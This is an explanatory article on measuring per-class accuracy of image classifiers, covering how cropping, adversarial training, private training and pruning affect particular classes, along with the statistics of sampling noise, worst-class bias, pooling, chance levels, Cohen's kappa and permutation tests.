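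The harm can carry over to other tasks. The researchers reused the networks on iNaturalist, a dataset of 10,000 classes of plants and animals, training only a new last layer. On one class, accuracy was 70% when the original ImageNet training left out random crops and 30% when it included them. The number of harmed classes depends on the architecture. For 26 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the researchers could reject the hypothesis that cropping helps ResNet-50, at 99% confidence. They could reject it for 7 classes with a vision transformer and for none with ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network.

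Balestriero and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy on some classes to crops that keep their label even when they no longer show the object. Networks could still recognise some classes from 8% of the picture, while for others accuracy began to drop once half of it was gone. When the researchers stopped cropping images of the harmed classes, accuracy on those classes fell just as before.

Kirichenko and colleagues traced this to how crops are labeled. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel but is still labeled "car", so the network learns to answer "car" when it sees a wheel. Improving accuracy on "wheel" therefore requires changing how images of cars are cropped. They identified the 50 classes whose false positives had increased most under strong cropping, and cropped images of those classes less severely. The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet in percent.

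| Cropping in training | All classes | 50 most harmed classes | Other 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class (down to 8%) | 76.8 | 53.9 | 78.0 |
| Mild for every class (down to 60%) | 74.7 | 59.1 | 75.5 |
| Strong, but none for the harmed classes | 76.1 | 43.0 | 77.9 |
| Strong, but milder for the 50 classes that attract wrong answers | 76.7 | 56.3 | 77.8 |

Leaving the harmed classes uncropped made them score much worse. Changing the classes that the model tends to predict by mistake recovered almost half of the loss and lowered top-1 accuracy by only 0.1 points.

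Much of the apparent harm from stronger cropping disappears when the labels are corrected. When Kirichenko and colleagues used the corrected ReaL labels, the average drop on the 50 classes with the largest losses shrank from 5 points to 1. Their networks' accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 63% to 47% with stronger cropping on the original labels, but on the corrected labels it was highest with the strongest cropping. For classes like this, cropping mostly changes which of several acceptable labels the network predicts.

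Some classes still lose accuracy on the corrected labels. The researchers picked those 50 classes for their losses on the original labels, which exaggerates how much the correction helps. Across all classes, 37 lost more than 4 points on the corrected labels, compared with 83 on the original ones, though none lost more than 11. The researchers also sorted the confusions in the most affected classes, leaving out animals because their labels are especially unreliable. About 53% involved similar but distinct things such as violins and cellos, 21% things that often appear together, 16% near-duplicates, and 10% unrelated things such as bath towels and pillows.

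### Whether augmentation helps or harms hard classes

Cui and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They added AutoAugment (which applies a learned mix of image operations), Mixup (which blends two images and their labels) and CutMix (which pastes part of one image into another) to the training of a vision transformer. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 1.4 points on the easy third, 2.5 on the medium third and 4.7 on the hard third.

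Both findings can be true, because the average of 333 classes can rise while some of them fall. If 50 classes in the hard third each lost 5 points, the others would need to gain about 6.4 points on average to produce the same result. In the first two rows of the table above, going from mild to strong cropping, the 50 harmed classes lost 5.2 points and the other 950 gained 2.5, so top-1 accuracy rose by 2.1.

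The studies also tested different changes to training. Balestriero and colleagues varied the cropping, whereas Cui and colleagues added other methods to training that already included random crops. This difference probably explains only part of the disagreement, because Kirichenko and colleagues saw similar confusions with colour changes and, on CIFAR-100, with Mixup. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) raises the same concern about methods that mix images. In Cui and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, Mixup raised accuracy on the hard third of classes by 1.4 points but lowered it on the easy third by 0.9.

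The claim that hard classes benefit most also depends on measuring gains in percentage points. Before the three methods were applied, the vision transformer misclassified 35.8% of the images in the hard third and 6.0% in the easy third. Augmentation removed a larger share of the errors in the easy third (about 23%) than in the hard third (about 13%).

### Adversarial training

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly, often invisibly, to make a classifier fail. Adversarial training looks for the most damaging small change to each training image and teaches the network to classify the altered image correctly. This makes attacks harder but usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

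Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, measured error rates by class on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 and attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. The table shows these rates, in percent, for the two hardest and two easiest classes. Without adversarial training, the attacks succeeded on every image.

| Class | Ordinary images, normal training | Ordinary images, adversarial training | Attacked images, adversarial training |
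|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3 | 34.8 | 82.7 |
| Dog | 10.0 | 26.9 | 66.4 |
| Car | 1.8 | 6.1 | 34.3 |
| Ship | 3.5 | 6.4 | 40.8 |

The "cat" class lost the most accuracy on ordinary images and gained the least protection. The loss is more even across classes in relative terms, since the error rate roughly tripled for both cats and cars.

Xu and colleagues use a simple model to show how the accuracy gap between classes can grow even when each class has the same number of examples. The model has two clouds of points, one compact and one spread out, separated by a straight boundary. An attacker can move every point a little towards the other cloud, so training has to separate two clouds whose centres are closer together. The best boundary then shifts towards the spread-out cloud, which raises the error on that class and lowers it on the compact one. The model correctly predicts the direction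 of the gap, but in the experiment errors rose on the easy classes too.

*Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) analyses two classes modelled as clouds of points with the same spread. If the classes are equally common, adversarial training lowers accuracy on both by the same amount. If one is rarer, the accuracy gap between them widens. In these models, varied appearance and a shortage of examples make a class harder to learn and also make it lose more accuracy under adversarial training.

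In *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025), "cat" and "deer" were still the most vulnerable classes of CIFAR-10. A method designed to even out accuracy across classes improved accuracy under attack for both, but some of the strong classes did slightly worse.

### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits how much any single training image can affect the finished model, so that little can be learned about that image from the model. During training, each image contributes a gradient, which describes how the weights should change to fit that image better. The usual method, DP-SGD, shortens any gradient that exceeds a maximum length, a step called clipping, and adds random noise to the sum of the gradients. The parameter ε measures how much information can leak, with smaller values giving more privacy.

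In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) cut the number of training images of the digit 8 in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits alone. Training with differential privacy, at an ε of 6.23, lowered the network's accuracy on 8 from 97% to 77% and on 2 from 99% to 98%.

A random batch of 256 images contained only two or three eights. At the start of training, the average gradient for 8 was also at least four times as long as those for the common digits, so clipping removed more of it. Clipping alone reduced accuracy on 8 to 93%, and clipping combined with noise accounts for the rest of the drop. Rarity isn't the only factor. When the researchers sorted wildlife photographs into eight broad classes, reptiles were relatively rare, but the private model still recognised them well.

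Later work suggests that large disparities are avoidable. Berrada, De and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, applied private training only to the final tuning of large pretrained networks. Their best model reached 88.5% on ImageNet at an ε of 8, 1.4 points below the same network tuned without privacy. On chest X-rays, their private models showed no larger differences between patients of different age, sex and race than the non-private ones did. This is good evidence about those patient groups but weaker evidence about individual ImageNet classes, because an average loss of 1.4 points could still include large losses on a few of them.

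### Model compression

Developers compress networks to make them run faster and use less memory. Pruning sets a share of the weights to zero, and quantization stores the weights with less numerical precision. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet for each level of pruning. For every class, they tested at the 5% significance level whether compression had changed the class accuracy minus the overall accuracy.

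| Compression | Top-1 accuracy (%) | Classes with a significant change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68 | – |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.46 | 68 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87 | 170 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02 | 372 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60 | 637 |
| Quantization, 16-bit | 76.65 | 58 |
| Quantization, 8-bit dynamic range | 76.10 | 144 |
| Quantization, 8-bit fixed point | 76.46 | 119 |

With 1,000 tests at the 5% level, about 50 significant results are expected by chance, so the 58 classes for 16-bit quantization are little evidence of any effect. The counts for heavier pruning are far too large to be explained by chance. Pruning half the weights lowered top-1 accuracy by only 0.8 points but changed the relative accuracy of 170 classes. Some of these classes gained, but the average loss was much larger than the average gain.

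Hooker and colleagues conclude that quantization affects classes more evenly than pruning does, which is true when the pruning is heavy. But 30% pruning affected fewer classes than 8-bit fixed-point quantization did (68 versus 119) at the same top-1 accuracy of 76.46%. These counts don't include the size of each change.

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, trace the uneven effect of pruning across groups of images to the size of each group's gradients and how close its images lie to the decision boundary. Even a small change in the network can cause it to misclassify images near that boundary.

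Doubtful labels matter here too. Hooker and colleagues identified the images on which the networks' most common answer changed after pruning. They asked 85 people to examine 1,230 images, some affected and some not. The label was wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected images and 9% of the others. The affected images also more often showed several objects (59% against 40%) and more often required a fine distinction between similar classes (44% against 9%). A class that loses accuracy under compression may therefore have many questionable labels. Rescoring it with corrected labels, as Kirichenko and colleagues did for cropping, would show how much of the loss is real.

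## How much of a difference between classes is noise

Even with perfect labels, accuracy on a class depends partly on which photographs are in the test set. Another 50 photographs of ostriches would give a slightly different score. This sampling noise is small for a whole test set but much larger for a single class, so per-class scores are less certain than the overall score.

### The standard error of a class accuracy

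Suppose a classifier would be right on a proportion p of all photographs of a class, and the test set contains n of them, drawn independently. Count each correct answer as 1 and each wrong answer as 0. A single answer then has mean p and variance p − p², or p(1 − p). The variances of independent answers add up, so the number of correct answers has variance np(1 − p). Dividing that number by n gives the accuracy and divides the variance by n². The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured accuracy and p:

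standard error = √[p(1 − p) / n]

With 50 test images, the standard error of a class's measured accuracy is 5.7 percentage points at 80% accuracy and 7.1 points at 50%. For accuracy over all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the standard error is 0.18 points at 80%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many images.

The usual 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the measured accuracy to 1.96 above it. This interval works badly for small samples. If a classifier gets all 50 images right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if there were no uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated test results for models whose true accuracy they had set. With 100 questions, the interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

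They recommend the Wilson interval or a similar Bayesian one. The Wilson interval contains every value of p that satisfies

|measured accuracy − p| ≤ 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

The standard error here comes from p and not from the measured accuracy, so it doesn't vanish when the score is perfect.

| Correct answers | Accuracy | Usual 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 20 | 40% | 18.5–61.5% | 21.9–61.3% |
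| 8 of 50 | 16% | 5.8–26.2% | 8.3–28.5% |
| 25 of 50 | 50% | 36.1–63.9% | 36.6–63.4% |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 68.9–91.1% | 67.0–88.8% |
| 50 of 50 | 100% | 100–100% | 92.9–100% |

The top row is the fox class from the worked example of dogs, cats and foxes. Its measured accuracy is 40%, but its true accuracy could easily be 25% or 60%.

The difference between two classes' accuracies is noisier than either accuracy alone, because the variances add. For two classes near 80% with 50 images each, the standard error of the difference is 8 points, so a gap of less than about 16 points could well be noise. Comparing two models on the same class is more precise, because both are tested on the same images and only the images that exactly one model classifies correctly affect the difference. Suppose one model gets 42 of 50 right, the other gets 38, and there are eight images that only one of them gets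 right. The standard error of the 8-point difference is then 5.5 points, compared with 8.0 if the scores were treated as independent.

All these formulas assume that the images are independent. Bowyer and colleagues show that intervals are too narrow when test questions come in clusters, such as several questions about the same passage. Several photographs of the same animal would cause the same problem.

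### The worst of a thousand classes

A confidence interval is valid for a class chosen before anyone saw the results, but it is misleading for the class with the lowest score, because that score is probably low partly by chance.

If a classifier's true accuracy is exactly 80% on each of 1,000 classes and it is tested on 50 images per class, the probability that it gets 30 or fewer images right in any one class is about 0.0009. About one of the 1,000 classes should therefore score that low. The worst class will score about 60% on average, and by the same reasoning the best will score about 96%. The table compares these scores with those of the ResNet-50 that Cui and colleagues trained on ImageNet.

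| | Every class truly at 80% | ResNet-50 on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Worst class | about 60% | 16% |
| Hard third | 74% | 59.4% |
| Medium third | 80% | 81.1% |
| Easy third | 86% | 93.1% |
| Best class | about 96% | 100% |

If all classes were equally hard, noise alone would still produce a gap of 12 points between the easiest and hardest thirds. ResNet-50's gap is 34 points, so most of it is not noise. Its worst class is more than 11 standard errors below 80%, which is too far to be noise, although wrong labels account for part of the shortfall.

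The perfect score is weaker evidence. A class with a true accuracy of 95% gets all 50 images right about one time in 13, so a network with many strong classes will have some perfect scores even if its true accuracy is below 100% on every class.

Measures of the spread in accuracy have the same bias. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined several such measures across groups of people, including the gap between the highest and lowest score, and found that all of them were too high on average. Dividing the same 5,000 people into more groups increased the bias, so a model's accuracy could seem to vary more across 40 languages than across 15 age bands even when the true differences were equal.

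For the variance, they give a simple correction:

true variance between classes ≈ observed variance − average squared standard error

Suppose average accuracy is 80%, with 50 images per class. Correcting for sampling noise reduces an observed standard deviation between classes of 20 points only to 19.4, but reduces one of 8 points to 5.8. The correction matters most when the classes have similar accuracies, which is also when someone might be deciding whether there is a problem.

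Intervals for the corrected variance are often calculated with the bootstrap, which redraws the test images many times, with repeats, and recalculates the result each time. Redrawing adds a second round of sampling noise, which also needs correcting. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people with a true accuracy of 80% in every group, so the true variance was zero. Across 1,000 simulations, none of the bootstrap intervals that corrected for only one round of noise contained zero, compared with 99.7% of those that corrected for both.

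### A simulated floor for the worst class

Simulation can also show how low the worst class would be expected to fall by chance. In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, Sharma and Dutta (2026) simulated this for the zero-shot models CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP.

A prediction set is a list of labels meant to contain the correct one with a chosen probability, here 90%, so the list is longer when the model is uncertain. Coverage is the share of images whose set contains the correct label. The coverage of a class is a proportion of its images, like accuracy, so it has the same kind of standard error.

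The researchers built the sets with split-conformal prediction, mainly in a version that works as follows:

1. For each of a batch of labelled images, rank the labels by the probability the model gives them. Add up the probabilities from the top of the ranking down to the correct label.
2. Choose a threshold that about 90% of these totals don't exceed.
3. For a new image, go down the ranking in the same way and include each label whose running total is within the threshold.

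If the model gives "dog" 60%, "cat" 30% and "fox" 10%, the running totals are 60%, 90% and 100%. With a threshold of 95%, the set is "dog" and "cat".

This method guarantees at least 90% coverage on average if the new images come from the same source as the labelled ones. It doesn't guarantee 90% for each class. Sharma and Dutta set the threshold on half of the ImageNet validation photographs and then applied it to ImageNet-Sketch, which has about 50 sketches for each of the same 1,000 classes.

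The effect of noise alone was estimated by simulating a model with exactly 90% coverage on every class. In each of 10,000 simulations, the number of covered images in each class was drawn from a binomial distribution, using the real number of test images, and the lowest class coverage was recorded. The floor is the 2.5th percentile of these lowest coverages. With 50 images per class, it was about 70%.

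On the sketches, overall coverage was about 86% for all three models, slightly below the target. But 10 to 12% of the classes fell below the 70% floor, and the worst class had no coverage. The 5th percentile of class coverage was between 52% and 57%. The simulation assumed 90% coverage, which is higher than the actual average, but this makes little difference. If every class had a true coverage of 86%, only about one in 1,000 would fall below 70% by chance.

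On Food-101, a set of food photographs, CLIP's lowest class coverage was 80%, the same as the simulated floor, so noise could explain it. On photographs of 196 car types, CLIP's coverage was 90% overall but only 18% on its worst class, well below the floor of 56%. The car test involved no change of image type, so a mixture of easy and hard classes is enough to cause coverage this low.

#### Which classes fail

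Sharma and Dutta found little relation between how classes scored on the original photographs and how vulnerable they were. They ranked the classes by coverage on sketches and compared this ranking with rankings by accuracy, coverage, confidence and the probability of the correct label on photographs. The rank correlations were only 0.06 to 0.19, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Noise in the class scores weakens such correlations, but probably not enough to hide a strong relationship when the classes differ this much.

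Accuracy on the sketches was a much better guide, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.72. This is partly because both scores come from the same images, and when the model's first choice was right, the set contained the correct label 97 to 99% of the time. In the failing classes, the correct label typically ranked between fifth and ninth, so the models mostly failed to recognise these sketches rather than narrowly missing the threshold. The researchers accept that they can't fully separate weak recognition from the effects of the method. There may be a better way to predict the failures from photographs, but the usual class scores are a poor guide.

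The largest SigLIP model reached 73% accuracy on the sketches, up from 66% for the smallest, but 11% of its classes were still below the floor.

The researchers also tried several ways to repair the sets. The table gives the results for CLIP on the sketches.

| How the threshold was set | Overall coverage | Worst class | Average labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, from photographs | 86.2% | 0% | 26.7 |
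| One per class, from photographs | 87.3% | 0% | 45.3 |
| One per cluster of similar classes, from photographs | 83.0% | 0% | 29.6 |
| Photographs, with scores realigned using unlabelled sketches | 89.8% | 0% | 27.9 |
| One per class, from labelled sketches | 91.1% | 75% | 39.2 |

Only labelled sketches of every class helped the worst class. Its coverage reached 75%, below the 90% target but above the floor, so noise could account for the remaining shortfall. This repair requires many sketches. With 15 labelled sketches per class, or 15,000 in total, the worst class reached only about 53%, and with five or fewer per class, every set had to include all 1,000 labels. Raising the target to 99.9% wasn't practical either, since the worst class rose to just 31% while the average set grew to 453 labels.

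### Separating weak classes from unlucky ones

A simulated floor shows whether there are weak classes, but it doesn't show how weak they are. One way to find out is to use separate images for choosing the classes and for scoring them. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, describe a procedure of this kind for questions put to language models. Applied to image classes, it goes like this:

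1. Split the images of each class at random into two halves.
2. Use one half to find the ten classes with the lowest accuracy.
3. Measure the accuracy of those ten classes on the other half.
4. Swap the halves, repeat the whole procedure with many random splits, and average the results.

For the imaginary classifier with every class at 80%, this gives about 80%, as it should. Zhang and colleagues used their version to measure how much models suffer when a question follows a long stretch of meaningless text. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.5 seemed to lose 16.9 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. Noise alone would have produced an apparent loss of 12.6 points, and the split procedure estimated the real loss at 5.3. The correction left most of a larger effect in place on another test, MMLU-Pro, where Mistral-Large-3's apparent loss fell only from 56.5 points to 51.8.

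Splitting the images makes the estimates less precise. With 25 images in each half, the standard error for a class at 80% accuracy rises from 5.7 to 8 points. The ranking also gets noisier, so the ten selected classes won't always be the ten that are truly weakest. Their score is unbiased for the classes selected, but it tends to be higher than the accuracy of the truly weakest ten.

Reporting a percentile is easier because it needs no extra images or calculations. The 5th percentile depends on the whole lower end of the list, so one unlucky class barely affects it. Sharma and Dutta therefore put more weight on percentiles than on the minimum. But percentiles are also biased. For the imaginary classifier, whose true accuracy is 80% in every class, the 5th percentile would be about 70% and the 10th about 72%. Like the average of the lowest tenth, a percentile can also hide complete failures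 in a few classes.

#### Pooling towards the mean

A very low score is more likely to be bad luck if most other classes score well, and pooling uses this information. It replaces each class accuracy with a compromise between that accuracy and the average:

estimate = w × class accuracy + (1 − w) × average accuracy

w = V / (V + squared standard error)

V is the true variance between classes, which one can estimate with the correction from Lum and colleagues. Suppose the average accuracy is 80% and the true standard deviation between classes is 10 points. A class that scored 60% on 50 images then gets an estimate of 65%. If it had scored 60% on only 10 images, the estimate would be 72%.

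*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) uses a more flexible version for groups that combine attributes such as age and sex, so that the estimate for a small group can also use data from groups that share its age or sex. As the paper explains, using each group's own score is unbiased but very noisy for small groups, while using the overall average for every group has little noise but is wrong wherever groups truly differ.

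Pooling can make it easier to find the weakest group. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) simulated clinical trials in which a treatment had no effect in one subgroup of patients. Pooled estimates correctly ranked that subgroup worst in 63 to 67% of trials, compared with 51% for separate estimates. Pooling wouldn't have this advantage on the ImageNet validation set if every class moved towards the same average and shared one estimate of the noise. Each class has 50 images, so all of them would move by the same fraction of their distance to the average and keep their order.

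However, pooling can hide a truly weak class, especially one with few images. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) describes this effect in school test results, where some subgroups had about two students per state and pooling drew their estimates towards the common mean. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) uses cross-validation to choose between pooled and separate estimates. One of its methods pools within a taxonomy. On ImageNet, this could pull a dog breed's score towards those of other dog breeds, which is more sensible than pulling it towards the average of all 1,000 classes.

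#### Repeated training and repeated testing

Training adds another kind of noise. Networks start from random weights and are trained on the images in random order, so training the same design twice gives two networks with different weaknesses. Berrada and colleagues trained 50 networks at each of several privacy levels on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed. Among the networks trained with differential privacy, class accuracies varied so much from one network to the next that it wasn't clear which class was the worst. Every network was tested on the same 1,000 images per class, so a lack of test images doesn't explain the variation. Some networks predicted "cat" too rarely and others too often, which also changed their accuracy on dogs.

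Class accuracies varied much less in networks trained without privacy and stopped early at a similar overall accuracy. Averaging the weights over the course of training also reduced the variation in the private networks. Class accuracies are therefore not always this unstable, but a single training run is weak evidence that a training method harms a particular class.

Training 50 networks takes 50 times as much compute as training one, which is rarely practical for large models. Averaging over seeds also shows how a training method tends to perform rather than how one particular network does. The networks are all tested on the same 50 photographs of each ImageNet class, so averaging doesn't remove the sampling noise from those photographs. Someone who wants to use one finished model needs more test images of each class.

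Finally, anyone who tests every class for weakness has to allow for the number of tests. For the imaginary classifier, a test at the 5% level flags a class as significantly below 80% if it gets 34 or fewer of its 50 images right. About 31 of the 1,000 classes would be flagged, although none is weak. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. A class is then flagged only if it gets 27 or fewer images right, an accuracy of 54% or less.

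The corrected test would miss most classes with a true accuracy of 60%, flagging them only 23% of the time, compared with 90% for the ordinary test. A milder alternative is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged classes. This misses fewer weak classes, but some classes will be flagged by chance. That is acceptable when the next step is to collect more photographs of the flagged classes and test them again.

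## Setting the chance level when there are few classes

The tests above compare the accuracy on one class with the classifier's own average. Testing whether the classifier recognises anything at all requires comparing it with guessing without looking at the images. With 1,000 classes of equal size, such guessing gets 0.1% of the images right, but with few classes it can score respectably, reaching 50% for two equal classes and about 33% for three.

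### Three ways to guess

A blind guesser gives each answer with a fixed probability, whatever the image shows. If it answers "dog" 30% of the time, it gets 30% of the dogs right on average. Its accuracy on a class is therefore the probability of that answer, and its expected top-1 accuracy is a weighted sum:

expected accuracy = sum over all classes of (prevalence of the class × probability of that answer)

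A uniform guesser picks each of m labels with probability 1/m. Because the class prevalences add up to 1, its expected accuracy is 1/m however unequal the classes are. Yauney and Mimno (2024) prove this in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, a paper on testing language models, and call 1/m the standard random baseline.

The majority baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the most common class, which equals that class's prevalence. No method that ignores the images can have a higher expected top-1 accuracy, because any other method sometimes guesses a class that is no more common.

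A proportional guesser gives each answer as often as the class occurs. Its expected accuracy is the sum of the squared prevalences.

Suppose that 80% of the test images show cats and 20% show dogs. The expected scores are:

| Guesser | Accuracy on cats | Accuracy on dogs | Top-1 accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always "cat" | 100% | 0% | 80% | 50% |
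| Proportional | 80% | 20% | 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% | 50% |

Top-1 accuracy ranges from 50% to 80%, although none of the guessers looks at the image. Balanced accuracy is 50% for all of them. A blind guesser's expected accuracy on each class is the probability that it answers with that class. These probabilities add up to 1, so their average over m classes, which is the expected balanced accuracy, is 1/m for any blind guesser and any mix of classes.

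In the earlier example of 120 dogs, 60 cats and 20 foxes, uniform guessing gives 33.3%, proportional guessing 46% and the majority baseline 60%. The classifier's top-1 accuracy of 80.5% is well above all three. Precision has a chance level too. When a blind guesser answers "fox", it is right 10% of the time, because 10% of the images are foxes. The classifier's precision for "fox" is 57.1%.

A classifier whose true top-1 accuracy is above the majority baseline must be using the images, but one below it may be using them too. If 80% of the images show cats and the rest show dogs, a classifier that is right on 75% of each has a top-1 accuracy of 75%, five points less than always answering "cat". Its balanced accuracy, also 75%, shows that it can tell the animals apart. Always answering "cat" is better for someone who only wants the fewest errors on this mix, but the classifier is better for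 someone who needs to find the dogs.

With two classes, the comparison with the majority baseline depends only on the images for which the classifier chooses the rarer class. If most images show cats and the rest show dogs, each correct "dog" gains one image over always answering "cat", and each wrong "dog" loses one. The classifier therefore beats the baseline only if its precision for "dog" is above 50%. Suppose 80 of 100 images show cats, and the classifier answers "dog" for 15 images and is right on ten of them. It gets 85 images right, compared with 80 for the baseline. But a fair coin comes up heads at least ten times in 15 tosses about 15% of the time, so the five-point lead could easily be luck.

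### Rescaled scores and Cohen's kappa

Accuracies on tasks with different chance levels are hard to compare directly. A common solution is to rescale them:

rescaled score = (accuracy − chance level) / (1 − chance level)

The rescaled score is 0 at chance, 1 for a perfect classifier and negative below chance. Suppose a model knows the answer for 60% of the images and guesses uniformly on the rest. Its accuracy is 80% with two options and 70% with four, but its rescaled score is 0.6 in both cases. Real models usually have partial knowledge of many images, so the score isn't literally the share of images that a model knows.

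In the test with 80% cats, a top-1 accuracy of 85% gives a rescaled score of 0.70 against uniform guessing, 0.53 against proportional guessing and 0.25 against the majority baseline. Readers therefore can't interpret a rescaled top-1 accuracy unless they know which guesser the paper used. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem because its chance level is always 1/m. For the dogs, cats and foxes, the rescaled balanced accuracy is (0.683 − 0.333) / 0.667, or 0.525. With two classes, the rescaled balanced accuracy equals the sum of the two per-class accuracies minus 1.

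Cohen's kappa uses the same formula for top-1 accuracy but calculates the chance level from the classifier's own answers:

chance level for kappa = sum over all classes of (prevalence of the class × share of answers naming that class)

The chance level in Cohen's kappa is the expected accuracy of a guesser that ignores the image and gives each answer as often as the classifier does. In the animal example, the classifier answered "dog" 129 times, "cat" 57 times and "fox" 14 times out of 200. The chance level is 0.60 × 0.645 + 0.30 × 0.285 + 0.10 × 0.07, or 48.0%, and kappa is (0.805 − 0.480) / (1 − 0.480), or about 0.63.

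Kappa can distinguish classifiers with the same top-1 accuracy. On the test with 80% cats, always answering "cat" gives a top-1 accuracy of 80% and a kappa of 0. A classifier that is right on 80% of the cats and 80% of the dogs has the same accuracy but a kappa of 0.49.

Unlike balanced accuracy, kappa changes with the class proportions. A classifier that gets 90% of each of two classes right has a kappa of 0.80 when the classes are equally common, and 0.43 when one of them makes up 95% of the images. Its rescaled balanced accuracy is 0.80 in both cases. Comparing kappas from test sets with different class proportions can therefore be misleading.

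### How high a guesser can score by luck

A chance level of 50% is an average over many guessers or many test sets. On any one test, a guesser will usually score somewhat higher or lower. The number of correct answers from a uniform guesser on n images follows a binomial distribution:

P(exactly k correct) = (number of ways to choose k of n images) × (1/m)^k × (1 − 1/m)^(n − k)

A classifier that guesses on 100 two-way items gets 50 right on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The probability that it gets 58 or more right is 6.7%, and for 59 or more it is 4.4%. A classifier therefore needs at least 59 correct answers to be significantly better than guessing in a one-sided test at the 5% level.

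Much of the literature on this comes from brain-signal research, where a classifier might predict from brain activity whether someone is imagining moving their left or right hand. Such experiments often have few trials. In *Exceeding chance level by chance*, Combrisson and Jerbi (2015) trained standard classifiers on random noise arbitrarily divided into classes. With small samples, accuracy on two classes sometimes reached 70% or more, although there was nothing to learn. They also published binomial thresholds that a score must exceed to be significant. The table below converts some of these into the fewest correct answers needed at the 5% level.

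| Test items | 2 classes | 4 classes | 8 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 (75%) | 9 (45%) | 6 (30%) |
| 40 | 26 (65%) | 16 (40%) | 10 (25%) |
| 100 | 59 (59%) | 33 (33%) | 19 (19%) |
| 200 | 113 (56.5%) | 61 (30.5%) | 34 (17%) |
| *Average for a uniform guesser* | *50%* | *25%* | *12.5%* |

Müller-Putz, Scherer and colleagues (2008), in *Better than random*, reach a different conclusion about a score of 59 out of 100 because they use a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% on each side. Their 95% limits for a guesser run from 40.39% to 59.61%, so 59% counts as no better than chance. A two-sided test makes sense if a very low score would also matter, for instance because it could mean that someone had swapped the labels. If the only question is whether a classifier beats guessing, the one-sided test is appropriate, but the researcher should choose it before seeing the score.

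Müller-Putz and colleagues also checked earlier results from their own group. In one study with four classes and 72 trials per class, one method had an accuracy of 32.6% for one of the eight participants. This result was only just significant, even though it was 7.6 percentage points above the 25% expected from guessing, because the limit for a guesser at the 1% level was 31.6%.

Larger models still have this problem. In *NeuroAtlas*, Kontras, Osselaer and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose models of brain signals on 17 brain–computer interface datasets. They rescaled balanced accuracy so that chance was always 50%, and calculated a significance threshold for each dataset. Many scores were above 50% but below their dataset's threshold.

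Their results also show that beating chance isn't enough to establish that a model uses the intended signal. On tasks where people imagined movements, most of the models passed the threshold until the researchers filtered the recordings and removed the first second after each cue to reduce the influence of eye movements. The models had probably been relying on eye movements rather than the brain activity of interest. An image classifier can similarly beat chance by recognising the background instead of the object.

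Missing the threshold doesn't show that a classifier is guessing, either, because a small test will often fail to detect a real but modest ability. A classifier with a true accuracy of 60% will reach the threshold of 59 correct out of 100 two-way items only about 62% of the time.

### Permutation tests

The binomial test assumes that the answers are independent and that the guesser picks every label equally often. A permutation test needs neither a formula for the guesser nor equal class sizes. For a finished classifier, it works like this:

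1. Calculate the classifier's accuracy on the test images.
2. Shuffle the true labels at random among the images, and score the same answers against the shuffled labels.
3. Repeat the shuffling many times.
4. Count how many of the scores, including the original one, are at least as high as the original. Their share of all the scores is the p-value.

If the original score is higher than the scores from 99 shuffles, it is the best of 100, and the p-value is 0.01.

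Shuffling doesn't change how many images are in each class or how many times the classifier gives each answer. The average score after shuffling is therefore the chance level used in Cohen's kappa, which is 48.0% for the dogs, cats and foxes. If a classifier always answers "cat" on the test with 80% cats, it scores 80% before and after every shuffle, so the p-value is 1. The same score would be highly significant in a binomial test against 50%.

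The permutation test takes more computation when researchers use cross-validation, because they have to retrain the classifier after each shuffle. Cross-validation means dividing the data into parts, training on all but one, testing on the remaining part, and repeating until every part has been used for testing. The training sets overlap, so the results from different parts aren't independent. *MVPA 7*, a set of teaching slides from the US National Institute of Mental Health, lists the binomial test for results without cross-validation and the permutation test for results with it.

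Shuffling individual labels still assumes that the images are exchangeable. If the test set has ten photographs of each animal, the shuffles break up these clusters and make chance scores look less variable than they are. Labels then have to be shuffled between animals, so that all ten photographs of an animal share the same label.

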